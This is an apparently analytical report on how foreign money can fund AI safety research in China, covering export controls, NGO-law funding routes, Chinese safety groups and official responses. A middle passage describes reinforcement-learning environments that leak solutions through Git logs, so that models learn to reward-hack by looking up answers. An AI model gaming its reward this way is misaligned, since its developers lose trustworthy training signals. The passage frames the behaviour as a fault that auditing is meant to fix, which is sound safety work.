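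The police gained a clearer role in checking how organisations handle data in October 2026. New inspection measures, which Xinhua summarised in August, cover network operators and anyone who handles data or personal information. Officers can check online or on site, order corrections and impose penalties. They must coordinate with other departments and avoid duplicate visits. A university that stores a large set of chat logs could be inspected for reasons unrelated to its foreign funder, but the officers would presumably ask who else had access to the logs.

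### The draft controls on AI exports

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed new limits on exports of 23 AI technologies related to large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026). The proposal would ban the export of some and require a licence for others. The public could comment until 15 November.

Since 16 October, the ministries have required anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register first, even though the list is not final. "Export" here includes selling ownership of a technology to someone abroad, licensing it for use abroad and letting a foreign owner take control of it. To register, the exporter gives the recipient's name and country, the technology's intended use and the expected price. The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained on 16 October that exporters decide for themselves whether their technology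 is on the list. A professor who is unsure whether her agent is covered can ask the ministry, but asking also brings the project to its attention.

The thresholds for large models are high. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine, reports that a model's core technology needs a licence if training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten most capable. An interpretability team that trains its own 7-billion-parameter model is far below the first two thresholds and has no chance of meeting the third. The thresholds for agents are easier to reach. One covers planning systems that can split a task into 20 or more steps with set levels of accuracy, and a good university laboratory might build one.

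The controls also exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, which is the most useful provision for safety researchers. As 荣 explains, the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter threshold but are exempt because anyone can download them. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the threshold, but it is closed and so gets no exemption. A Beijing team could discuss Qwen's internals with colleagues in California, but Baidu could need a licence to send them ERNIE's weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals do not cover access through a website or programming interface, so foreigners could still question ERNIE that way.

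The exemption covers only what has "already" become public, so it does not cover a new method that a team shares with a foreign funder in an unpublished draft. For restricted technology, the spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-source release and for joint research that uses overseas resources, with approval almost as soon as the exporter applies. A grant from an American foundation might count as an overseas resource, but the ministry has not said so. The simplest precaution is to publish the method before sharing it with the funder.

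Safety research on cyberattacks is the most exposed to export controls. The draft would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws. Safety teams test models for these abilities to judge how dangerous the models are. A test score is probably harmless, but the software that produced it might be a working attack tool, and a foreign partner would need that software to repeat the experiment.

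Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who say the list won't impede global exchange. They are probably right about interpretability research on open models, because none of the categories that the ministry, Global Times or 荣 describes is a method for studying how a model works.

### Half a million dollars for a Beijing laboratory

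Suppose an American foundation wants to give $500,000 over two years to a professor at a public university in Beijing. Her team would study what happens inside an open Chinese model just before it makes a false statement, and would publish the results. The sum is about 3.5 million yuan, slightly more than the direct costs of one of NSFC's key support grants in 2025, so her university would notice it. American rules on funding work in China could block any of the five routes below, even if Chinese law allows it.

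| Route | Who must approve | Who else can refuse or stop it | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered office | A professional supervisory unit, then the police | The university, by declining the grant | The police, the supervisory unit, the tax office, and anyone who reads the annual report |
| Temporary activity | The university and any authority whose consent it needs | The police, even after the filing | The university, its bank and the police |
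| Direct university agreement | The Chinese university and its American partner | The authorities above the Chinese university, or the police if they see the foundation as the real funder | Both universities and the bank |
| Commercial contract | The university or company selling the research | The police, or the commerce ministry if the results are on its list | The bank, the tax office and perhaps the commerce ministry |
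| Fellowship in Singapore or Hong Kong | The host university, local immigration officials and usually the fellow's employer in Beijing | Chinese border officials, or the commerce ministry through an exit ban | The host, the employer and border officials |

**An office** makes little sense for one grant. The foundation would need premises, a chief representative and a yearly audit before the professor received any money, which could cost a large part of the $500,000. The main uncertainty is who would sponsor the office. AI safety falls between science, industry and cybersecurity, so each possible supervisory unit might send the foundation to another. The law doesn't let the foundation appeal to the police if a unit refuses, because the police consider an application only after a unit has approved it.

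**A temporary activity** fits better. For the work to start on 1 March 2027, the university would have to file by 14 February. The filing would last a year at most, so the university would have to file again for the second year. A careful foundation would send $250,000 with each filing instead of the whole sum at the start. Each payment would go into the university's account, and the professor would have to spend it under the university's rules.

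This route has the firmest legal basis for work that stays in Beijing. The law names public institutions as partners and science as a permitted field, and the police would have the agreement before anyone started work. But the professor needs an administrator to sign the agreement, and the administrator can refuse without giving the foundation a reason. The police can also decide later that the project harms national interests. Limiting the agreement to open models and published results would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

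A direct agreement between the foundation and the university would not by itself qualify for the academic exemption, so both could face penalties if the foundation skipped the filing. The foundation could instead give the money to an American university, whose researchers would work with the Beijing team and pass on part of the grant. Real collaboration between the two laboratories would bring the project much closer to what Article 53 describes.

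The law has no rule for money that passes through an exempt institution. If the American university designed half the experiments, the police would have little reason to investigate where its money came from. If it kept 5% for administration and forwarded the rest, they could call the arrangement covert financing. A funder can't tell from the text where between these two cases a lawful exchange becomes an unlawful grant. The Chinese university may also ask its partner to name the original donor, and a false answer would make an innocent arrangement look like concealment.

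**A commercial contract** would not free an unregistered foundation from the NGO law, which forbids it to "entrust" work as well as to finance it. This applies whether the foundation buys the research from the university or from a company that the professor owns. Paying the company might also be a second breach, because the law forbids any overseas group to finance profit-making activity.

The NGO law covers only nonprofits, so a for-profit American AI developer could hire the university to examine one of its models under an ordinary research contract. Ownership would be the difficult clause, because the university would have to register the transfer if the developer took ownership of a technology on the draft export list. The developer could avoid most of this problem by letting the university keep the rights and publish the method. But if the foundation secretly reimbursed the developer,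 the arrangement would again look like covert financing.

**Fellowships** would let the foundation pay five young researchers from the professor's group $100,000 each to spend a year at a university in Singapore or Hong Kong. The NGO law governs activities on the mainland, so it doesn't cover work the fellows do elsewhere. The foundation would have to recruit carefully, because a selection workshop in Beijing would be an activity on the mainland. The professor's laboratory would get no money and would lose five people for a year.

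Hong Kong and Singapore carry different legal risks. The NGO law treats Hong Kong as outside the mainland, but the city has had its own ordinance on state secrets and external interference since March 2024. Singapore is outside the reach of China's courts, but a fellow who returns to China will be subject to them again.

State Council rules in force since 15 September 2026, which Xinhua published in full, also let the commerce ministry and other departments stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken export rules in ways that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The rules set terms of six months to three years for some other exit bans but give none for this one. Officials must give the person written reasons unless doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation. In an official interview about the rules, the three departments responsible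 said one problem they wanted to solve was people leaving improperly and then illegally transferring technology abroad.

A genuine fellowship is not improper. The fellow must state her real purpose when she leaves, and whoever writes her invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. An organisation that issues a false letter can be fined up to 50,000 yuan. A letter that describes a year of paid research as a short conference visit would put both the fellow and the letter writer in the wrong for no benefit.

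The Chinese government can remain interested in a technology after its developer moves to Singapore. As 荣 recounts, the AI agent company Manus moved its headquarters and core staff there in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China's economic planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus said in August that the deal was over. One researcher studying an open model is a far smaller case, but it raises a similar legal question if she brings unpublished work from her Beijing laboratory. She should have no difficulty taking a laptop with her own notes and a copy of Qwen. If it also held the code of an advanced agent that her university had not released, she could be exporting a restricted technology, even without selling it.

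## Privately funded safety groups in China and what happened to them

At least five AI safety projects in China have started outside state programmes. Officials do not appear to have stopped any of them. The three with strong connections to state institutions have gained some official standing. Officials seem to have ignored two smaller groups without such connections, whose main difficulty has been money.

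### Concordia AI

The best known of the five is Concordia AI (安远, Anyuan). Ng, a member of its staff, describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise. A social enterprise can be a company or a nonprofit, and can be funded by contracts, grants or both, so the label doesn't show how Concordia is registered or where its income comes from. A foreign foundation would need to know whether it is a company, because the NGO law does not accept a company as the partner for a temporary activity.

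In 2023 Lao Mein considered Concordia the only significant safety group in China, but complained that it did nothing except field-building, which means getting people interested in a field and helping them enter it. Concordia now also tests models. Its public risk monitor scores 47 frontier models on capability and safety, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic score higher on safety than the Chinese companies. The Cognitive Revolution observes that Concordia still publishes the scores on the open internet in Chinese and English without apparent difficulty.

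Concordia can name the models it tests, while CAICT mostly doesn't, probably because Concordia doesn't need companies to volunteer their models. Anyone can test a model that is free to download or on public sale.

Concordia's contact with officials is frequent and mostly technical. It belongs to TC260's working group, helped draft Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, and has hosted forums at the state-backed World AI Conference. These are mild forms of adoption by the state. The working group is too large for membership to be a special favour, but the laboratory, a state body, did not have to involve a private group in drafting its framework.

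In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited the United States. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a Politico report that the delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley and events around the UN General Assembly. One subject discussed was whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of increasingly powerful systems.

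That trip was more likely to anger officials than the risk monitor was, because Beijing had already rejected American calls for a slowdown. No objection has become public, but the trip became news only a few weeks ago, and an official who disliked it would probably have complained to Concordia in private.

Concordia is useful to the government in ways a small laboratory is not. It explains Chinese policy to foreigners who might otherwise assume there is none, and it tells Chinese institutions what foreign researchers are working on. Most of its criticism is of companies' models. A group that published equally good work on how the police use AI could not expect the same treatment.

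### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings, so they need no permanent office in China. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, started them in October 2023. More than 20 scientists and governance experts met for three days at Ditchley Park, an English country house. According to Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, their joint statement called AI safety a global common interest that deserved public and private investment.

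Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Safe AI Forum, a Western nonprofit, organised the Venice meeting with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by a billionaire investor. Tsinghua AIR reports that the forum organised the London meeting with an Oxford University institute for AI governance. All these organisers are foreign, so foreign money probably paid for both meetings.

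The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute with government support, initiated the March 2024 meeting in Beijing. Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) calls it the first high-level closed-door forum on AI security in China. The foreign guests therefore had a local institution to answer for them if the police asked who had invited them and why.

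Chinese authorities have tolerated the dialogues and, to a limited extent, adopted them. Chinese professors usually need their university's permission to travel abroad for such events, and Yao and Zhang have attended three in Europe. Their university, which is state-run, also advertises the results. After participants in the Venice meeting declared AI safety a "global public good", Zhang's institute reprinted an article about the meeting on the university's website. The article, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), came from a WeChat account that apparently belongs to the Safe AI Forum, the foreign nonprofit that organized it.

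A nonprofit that can recruit Andrew Yao has reason to be encouraged, because few administrators would want to tell a scientist whom Xi has publicly praised not to attend a conference. A lecturer at a provincial university who accepted a ticket from the same nonprofit would not have that protection.

### A hub at Tsinghua

In July 2026 Tsinghua University's College of AI opened a safety hub where visiting researchers can work and exchange ideas. Tsinghua University (2026) listed the launch in its news on 21 July under a name that translates roughly as the Qingzhi AI Safety Hub. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who attended, could find no coverage in English.

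Speakers at the launch cited the hubs Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London as models. They had counted about 16 such hubs worldwide and wanted theirs to rank among the top few. The hub plans to host foreign researchers in Beijing for residencies and to pay for its own students to visit hubs abroad. One of the five founding members of its leadership group is a European professor who is taking a post at Tsinghua.

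According to the podcast's host, the organisers said the hub's money came from neither the government nor the university, and he guessed that it was philanthropic. A Chinese donor could have given it without filing with the police, as a foreign foundation would normally have to. The hub would be a foreign-linked project either way, because it has a European board member and an exchange programme.

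Tsinghua, a public university, has adopted the hub, giving it the university's name, a home and a launch ceremony. It helps that Yao is the college's dean, as Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) notes. The launch is evidence only that the rest of the government tolerates the hub. It is still the clearest sign that private money can pay for frontier AI safety work in Beijing when a well-connected institution receives it. The hub is only a few months old, and it will face a harder test when a foreign resident first asks for access to a company's unreleased model.

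### CSAGI and aisafety-cn

In 2023, CSAGI was the only group in China that Lao Mein knew of doing technical alignment work. Its founder, Zhu Xiaohu, paid for everything himself. He had been unable to navigate the application process for Western nonprofit funding. Chinese members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has financed much Western AI safety work, had told Lao Mein they would be interested in supporting Zhu. Lao Mein theorized that Zhu and these potential donors each assumed the other would already have made contact if Zhu needed funding.

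In a reply on LessWrong, Zhu wrote that CSAGI was working on "ontological crises", which arise when an AI system's goal refers to things that no longer appear in its picture of the world. For example, engineers might tell a system to protect a company's "customers", and the system might later replace that category with a detailed model of individual people, accounts and automated buyers. It would then be unclear from the instruction whom the system should protect. Zhu wanted to analyse such cases with model theory, the branch of logic that studies how formal statements relate to the structures they describe. He wrote that a lack of money and people was slowing the work, and that he would share it when it was ready.

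The group's website had already been offline for some time. There is no sign of official contact, so CSAGI fits "no response" better than any other case. It also resembles the kind of project for which Lao Mein forecast "nothing", except that it lacked significant funding. CSAGI was a logician's self-financed project with a broken website, so officials had very little to respond to.

The aisafety-cn community is younger and more commercial in outlook. In November 2026 two of its organisers, CMLKevin and Sun, published a plan and appeal for support, *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*. They describe the community as one of the largest AI safety communities in China. It runs courses, whose students often work at AI laboratories. The organisers mention no legal form, budget or existing donor, but they welcome research partnerships, investments and donations, and especially contact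 with experienced Western researchers.

Their plan concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Chinese laboratories buy many of these tasks, called environments, from outside suppliers, and a careless supplier may leave a way to cheat. In a set that the phone maker Xiaomi released, two thirds of the environments leaked information through Git logs, which record earlier changes to a program. A model asked to repair some code could look up the repair in the log and get the reward. Training would then make it better at looking for shortcuts, and it might also look for them in other work.

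CMLKevin and Sun want to place a team inside the laboratories to find and fix such faults. They estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm, because managers want senior researchers on capabilities and regard delay as too expensive. The team would also publish regular reports on the failures it found, and they hope it would help draft national and international standards for safety during training.

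Two auditors at each of five companies, on salaries of $50,000 to $100,000, would cost between $500,000 and $1 million a year. A Chinese company could pay its share as an ordinary business expense. A foreign foundation could not simply send the money, and its auditors would see unreleased training material inside companies that Beijing regards as strategic. The public reports would also create a commercial problem, since a company may not want its mistakes published even if it welcomes help fixing them.

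The organisers say they are on good terms with several laboratories, but they mention no dealings with officials. The government has not visibly responded so far. It is too early to conclude much from that, because the audits have not begun and the appeal is three weeks old.

### The groups that leave no trace

These cases probably make China look safer for private projects than it is. People hear about a group once it has published a paper, held an event or asked for money in English. A group that officials discouraged in its first month would have done none of these things.

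Suppose that ten small groups start work. Four run out of money, three close after a university administrator or a police officer advises them to, and three survive. An outsider who studies only the survivors will find no restriction and miss the three closures that officials caused. The founders of the closed groups have little reason to correct this impression, because a public complaint could harm their careers and a verbal warning gives them no document to show.

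CSAGI's website is dead, and outsiders can't be sure why. The most likely reason is lack of money, since its founder said he was short of it. But the site would look the same if he had lost interest, taken a job or been visited by the police. The five cases therefore show that private safety work can survive in China, but not how often it does.

### Why independent researchers have so little money

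Nick Corvino complains in ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". According to EconoTimes's summary of his essay, philanthropy is limited and there are few established full-time posts. He argues that the funding structure and the rules for nonprofits favour people inside established institutions. Researchers outside them can try to sell safety services, but then they depend on finding paying customers.

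Charitable giving in China is substantial. Corvino dates the modern charitable sector's growth to the 2008 Sichuan earthquake and treats the 2016 Charity Law as a milestone in its regulation. *Giving China 2024*, a report by a Tsinghua institute and the research firm Yishan Data, estimates that social organisations and Red Cross bodies received money and goods worth 151 billion yuan in 2023. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan of this, or 9.65%.

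If 0.1% of donations to scientific research had gone to AI safety, the field would have received 14.6 million yuan, or about $2 million. That would pay nearly 70 graduates for a year at Lao Mein's lower rate of $30,000, so even a very small shift in what donors fund could change the field substantially.

The figures don't show whether anything like this has happened. As EconoTimes points out, they have no separate line for AI safety. "Scientific research" could mean a cancer laboratory or a telescope, and the totals include donated goods, which can't be used to pay salaries. The figures also cover 2023, when hardly anyone in China worked on AI safety, and they would not include a gift made directly to a researcher.

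Companies gave 76.58% of the 2023 total and individuals gave 22.42%. A company that needs the goodwill of regulators has good reason to fund a school or a hospital rather than research into the disputed question of whether AI might escape human control. The host of The Cognitive Revolution found the same caution when he compared China with the United States. In his account, American safety groups began when a few people with an unpopular idea convinced a wealthy patron. Chinese nonprofits face a heavier approval process and mostly provide services that everyone already agrees are good, so similar research in China developed in universities.

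The Tsinghua hub is a partial exception, and the podcast's host treats it as one. It suggests that Corvino is right about independent researchers, but that donors have begun to accept the subject when a university backs it. This is little help to someone like Zhu, who had neither a professorship nor a university's backing. A talented graduate facing the same choice will usually take a job at a company or university and do safety research there if the employer allows it.

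### Should a funder hire researchers or spread ideas?

Lao Mein proposed addressing the shortage with good salaries, arguing in another 2023 post that AI safety could not take off in China without a group of well-paid people doing technical alignment. Colleagues who heard about AI risk found it interesting and did not deny it, but they went back to their work, saying they would consider changing jobs if a company paid enough. Lao Mein thought a salary of $50,000 to $100,000, which was high for a researcher with a doctorate, would give the subject more prestige than speeches could. Lao Mein's gut feeling was that ten graduates doing alignment research in Shanghai would do more to build the field than ten expatriates promoting it in Beijing.

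Part of Lao Mein's argument was that many Chinese people regarded volunteering and charity as naive, so an appeal to save the world would fail where a good job offer would succeed. In *On Social Reality in China*, alkjash (2026) also sees a deep cynicism about other people's motives, along with a nationalism rooted in past humiliation by foreign powers. But alkjash left China at age four and calls the essay a set of intuitions and anecdotes.

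Several readers disagreed with Lao Mein. One, who had lived in China until 2015, knew many young Chinese people with altruistic ideals and had given a Chinese magazine an interview about AI safety. The interview drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments, and a few people who read it got in touch because they wanted to help. That is a good response, but reading an interview is much easier than changing careers.

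Another reader worried about the quality of recruits. High salaries attract people who are motivated by money, and Western attempts to build the field had already brought in people who made no progress on the central problems. This objection is harder to answer, because a foreign funder with no Chinese-speaking researchers could easily hire ten competent engineers who renamed their existing work "alignment". Lao Mein's plan requires someone who can pick the right people, and in 2023 very few people in China could have done so.

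jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, approaches the question from the companies' side. The post follows an essay whose title, *The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China*, shares Lao Mein's distrust of imported methods. Its author has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Lao Mein thought Western advocacy failed because it offered no pay or status. On jacquesthibs's account, it may also fail because it starts from a possibility that the audience does not expect. Both views favour the approach of aisafety-cn, which offers laboratories help with a fault that already spoils their training runs. jacquesthibs adds that opinion could shift quickly.

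Western ideas about AI safety reach Chinese readers even when no one is hired to spread them. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found Chinese versions of several well-known Western essays, usually with the politics removed. A financial news service published almost all of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but left out the paragraph that named the Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". The publishers probably made these changes themselves, expecting officials to accept the argument about AI but not the one about the Party.

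Chan (2026) makes a more ambitious case for persuasion in *How China became climate-pilled*. Chan believes that Chinese leaders began to take climate change seriously around the late 2000s, and that AI safety must likewise look like a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. If the parallel holds, Chinese scientists can make the argument far better than visiting activists. Lao Mein partly agreed. Asked how ideas reach the Party, Lao Mein named expert opinion, officials' conversations with engineer friends, the general mood among scientists and articles by influential writers. Paying researchers would produce more experts, but someone would still have to persuade the Party.

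Chinese effective altruists had been trying to build a field for more than five years without success, and Lao Mein also predicted that nothing would change in another five if they continued the same way. That prediction has since failed, as Chinese researchers now publish more than fifty frontier safety papers a month. No donor carried out the hiring plan on any scale, so the plan can't explain the growth. Most of it came from professors who already had salaries. Meanwhile, eminent scientists had made the subject respectable, and models had begun to misbehave in ways that researchers could measure.

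The record favours combining the two approaches, with Chinese institutions employing the researchers and Chinese experts doing the persuading. The choice of approach also affects which part of the law matters most to a foreign funder. A bank or the police can trace salary payments, even when the research is harmless. Public advocacy may cost very little, but it comes closer to the political activity that overseas groups are barred from financing.

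## What it means for a project to be ignored or noticed

A project that officials ignore can usually carry on, but without any sign of official approval, it has to persuade each university, bank and company to deal with it. Official notice can bring a project status and data, or end it. Foreign funders in health and climate have worked in China for decades with the support of a ministry. But in 2015 and 2016, the authorities closed or broke up several rights and labour groups that took foreign money. This contrast suggests that interpretability research and much model testing could be accepted in China, but that a foreign-funded campaign for a pause in AI development could not.

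### How each response changes the work

Take an invented team of ten in Hangzhou that tests AI models for deception. Its daily work would probably look like this under each response:

| Part of the work | No response | Tolerance | Adoption | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Graduates hesitate to join an unknown employer. | Much the same, though staff know that an official has seen the work. | A state title or university post attracts applicants. | Staff leave to protect their careers. |
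| Bank transfers | Domestic payments go through. A clerk may query money from abroad. | The Chinese partner can show the bank its police filing. | State money arrives through the host's usual accounts. | The partner stops accepting the money. |
| University partners | Each administrator decides alone and may refuse. | Existing partners stay, but new ones ask questions. | Universities offer to join. | The university ends the agreement, perhaps without giving a reason. |
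| Computing power | The team rents it at the market price. | The same. | A public laboratory shares its machines. | The host closes the team's accounts. |
| Publication | The team publishes what it likes. | The team avoids subjects that might annoy the official. | The sponsor may want to read drafts. | The host asks the team to delay or withdraw a paper. |
| Travel | Staff make their own arrangements. | An official may ask whom they met. | Staff need the host's permission. | An employer refuses leave, or border officials stop the traveller. |
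| Access to companies | The team tests only public models. | Engineers may talk informally. | Companies may share unreleased models. | Companies stop replying. |

Only a project without foreign money can count on getting no government response at all. Foreign money normally involves a police filing, so the best outcome for a foreign-funded project is that nobody follows up on the filing.

Even an ignored team can break rules without meaning to. The Hangzhou testers would want to compare Chinese models with American ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't officially support users in mainland China. Many Chinese developers therefore use relay services, which pass their questions on to the foreign model. *Leaks and backdoors* (The Star, 2026) reports that the MSS warned in June that such services could leak data and send it abroad without authorisation. The team might use a relay for years without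 trouble, but if officers later examined its computers for some other reason, they could easily hold the relay account against it.

Travel abroad has become harder for some of the people a safety project would most like to hire. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to leave the country. Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms* reports that the authorities decide whom to restrict based on strategic value, regardless of rank or employer. Even a project in good standing could have its best-known adviser kept from attending its workshop in Singapore.

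### Silence gives partners nothing to go on

Being ignored has advantages. The Hangzhou team could choose its own questions, change them in a week and publish a result that embarrassed a large company. For two or three theorists supported by a Chinese donor, being ignored may be the best option available.

Being ignored works less well once a team needs a signature. A university administrator may want to know what her superiors think of deception research, but she will find no policy on it and no colleague who has approved a similar agreement. Nobody will complain if she refuses, whereas signing makes her responsible for the decision. Foreign nonprofits meet the same reluctance when they look for a professional supervisory unit to sponsor them. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises them to start with temporary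 activities, so that a possible sponsor can see how they work before committing.

An ignored project also has no defender if the politics change. An official who approved a project would have to explain himself if it turned out to be dangerous, so he has a reason to argue that it isn't. Nobody in the government has that reason to defend the Hangzhou team. Its years of quiet work wouldn't help it much either, because an officer opening a file on the team for the first time could just as easily see them as concealment.

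A subject can become politically sensitive after a project on it has been funded. "Lying flat", the choice to opt out of China's competitive work culture, became a popular phrase around 2021, according to Liang's *How ‘lying flat’ went from a niche subculture to mainstream phenomenon*. In April 2026 the Ministry of State Security accused foreign organisations of paying people to promote it. Anyone who had taken a foreign grant in 2022 to write about exhausted young workers was now close to a national security case, without having done anything new.

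### What adoption costs

Adoption would solve many of the Hangzhou team's problems. A state laboratory could lend it computers, and companies that wanted good relations with regulators would answer its emails. It might also get access to records of real failures, which companies rarely publish.

But a sponsor gains a say in what the team does. A regulator may want 2,000 test questions about political rumours, and half the staff could spend the spring writing them. A laboratory that builds its own models may want to use the deception test to train an office agent that customers trust. That work would be useful, and some of it would improve safety, but it would also serve the national drive for more capable AI. The team would find it hard to refuse either request while it depended on the sponsor's computers.

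Chinese think tanks have made a similar bargain. MERICS's *Whispering advice roaring praises* (2024), a report from a German institute that studies China, finds that the think tanks closest to the party-state increasingly dominate exchanges with foreigners. Their researchers also face propaganda red lines and more red tape when they deal with partners abroad. A safety team with an official title might therefore get a vice minister to read its paper on loss of control but need permission to discuss it in London.

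Official approval in China can also cause trouble for foreign funders at home. The advocacy group State Armor (2025) accuses Energy Foundation China, an American climate funder with a Chinese government supervisor, of following Party guidance and undermining American security. The choice of host institution can cause trouble too. In *Research Cooperation Threatens National Security?*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, Tang (2026) objects that 88 of the 130 foreign entities on a US Defense Department list are Chinese universities and research institutes. The department has ordered 30 American universities to review their links with listed entities. An American partner may therefore have to avoid the most prestigious Chinese host.

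### Restriction by private warning

Officials can restrict a project without issuing a ban. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reports that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang advised AI researchers and company heads against visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal technical progress or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips. There was no formal travel ban at the time, so researchers who stayed home had no official order to show conference organisers.

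China's economic planners used the same method with investors in late April 2026, when they quietly told the AI companies Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without clearance, Fortune (2026) reports. Reuters could not immediately verify the story when Bloomberg first reported it, according to The Standard's *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports*. Private instructions are difficult to verify because recipients have little to gain by talking about them.

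A safety project would probably learn of a warning indirectly. Suppose a security officer calls the international office at the Hangzhou team's partner university. The office tells the professor that the agreement needs further study, and the professor tells the foreign funder that the dates no longer work. The funder, knowing only of a scheduling problem, proposes new dates. Universities are slow for many innocent reasons, so one postponement means little. After a third postponement, the funder should stop pressing, because the professor may be unable to explain and each new message adds to the record of her foreign contacts.

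### Two American funders with ministries behind them

The Gates Foundation is the best example of a large foreign funder that officials have welcomed. It opened a Beijing office in 2007 under the sponsorship of the Ministry of Health and has given at least $573 million to Chinese organisations since 2002, according to Schwab in *Why is Gates giving $600 million to China?*. Schwab, a critic of the foundation, treats the figure as evidence of too close a relationship. It also shows how much foreign money can enter China when officials want the work it funds.

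Much of it went to problems the government was already trying to solve. China had about 900,000 new tuberculosis cases a year, and in 2009 the Gates Foundation and the health ministry began a six-year programme to test better ways of controlling the disease. When the Overseas NGO Law came into force in 2017, the foundation was among the first 62 groups to register (Xie, 2017, *Gates foundation, 61 other overseas NGO's register in China under new law*).

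The foundation also gave officials a stake in its research by setting up a drug discovery institute with Tsinghua University and the Beijing city government in 2016. It later promised the institute $50 million over five years, which the city agreed to match, according to Garowe Online's *Gates Foundation renews partnership with China on global health*. Xi met Bill Gates in Beijing on 16 June 2023, according to Armenpress. The relationship has lasted, and at a meeting in April 2026 the director of China CDC, the national disease control centre, praised the tuberculosis project and proposed working together in more areas (China CDC, 2026).

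An AI safety funder could copy the matching grant but is unlikely to get an audience with Xi. If Hangzhou matched 3 million yuan from abroad with 3 million of its own, a city official would have approved the research and would have a reason to defend it.

Energy Foundation China has lasted even longer. Its *Introduction* states that it is a grantmaking charity registered in California and has worked in China since 1999. In China, it is registered with the Beijing police and supervised by the NDRC, the economic planning agency. Its mission includes net-zero greenhouse gas emissions, cleaner air, and "green and equitable growth", a phrase that a Chinese planner could easily use in a report.

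Energy policy is politically sensitive because it affects coal jobs, electricity prices and the country's dependence on imported fuel. An American foundation can still work on it in Beijing because the agency that plans the energy system supervises the foundation and can steer it away from unwelcome questions. This is a useful precedent for research on AI regulation that a ministry asks for.

### The registered offices and their sponsors

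Foreign nonprofits had 728 registered offices in China in March 2026, according to Morgan Lewis. They opened 62 in 2025, the most in five years. Growth had been slow before that. China Development Brief's *The Statistics on ONGO Registrations and Temporary Activities by December 2019* gives the police ministry's count of 511 offices at the end of that year, and ChinaFile counted 611 by June 2022. ChinaFile also counted 4,257 filings for temporary activities since the law on foreign nonprofits took effect, about seven for every office.

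Many of the offices have little in common with a research funder. China Development Brief found that 101 of the roughly 220 offices in an early count (45.7%) worked on economics, a category that includes chambers of commerce and trade associations. ChinaFile's review of the law's first six months listed 17 of the first 43 American offices in trade, 13 in education and 11 in health. ChinaFile also found that Shanghai's commerce commission sponsored more offices than any other body in the country.

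In 2017, provincial bodies sponsored 131 offices, while national ministries and similar bodies sponsored 55, according to China Development Brief. The health commission and the NDRC were both among the top five national sponsors, so neither Gates nor Energy Foundation China was asking its sponsor to do something unprecedented. These figures are nine years old and the proportions may have changed, but they suggest that an AI safety funder should first look for a sponsor at the city or provincial level.

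Shanghai looks the most promising. Its science and technology commission sponsored PATH, an American health technology nonprofit, when PATH registered an office there during the COVID-19 pandemic. The commission also helped pay for Shanghai's 2025 research grants on large models, so it knows the subject.

The city has also tried to make sponsors easier to find. Since January 2025 the Pudong district has had a matchmaking service for foreign groups that need one. Since January 2026 the authorities in Lin-gang, a special economic area within Pudong, have been able to sponsor technology groups themselves. Morgan Lewis lists other benefits, including easier access to the international internet for research and repayment of half of some costs, up to 2 million yuan for global events. Groups still setting up an office can also claim for temporary activities. A local official who wants to attract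 foreign organisations might see an AI safety institute as a success to report, although the police still decide whether to register it.

### The groups that the authorities closed

Rights and labour groups had a very different experience. In December 2015 police in Guangdong detained staff from several organisations that helped factory workers bargain with their employers. State media accused Zeng Feiyang, who ran the best known of them, of taking foreign money. In September 2016 a court gave him a suspended three-year sentence for gathering a crowd to disturb public order.

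In January 2016 the authorities held Peter Dahlin, a Swede whose Beijing group trained and supported rights lawyers, for about three weeks. State television broadcast his confession, and China then deported him.

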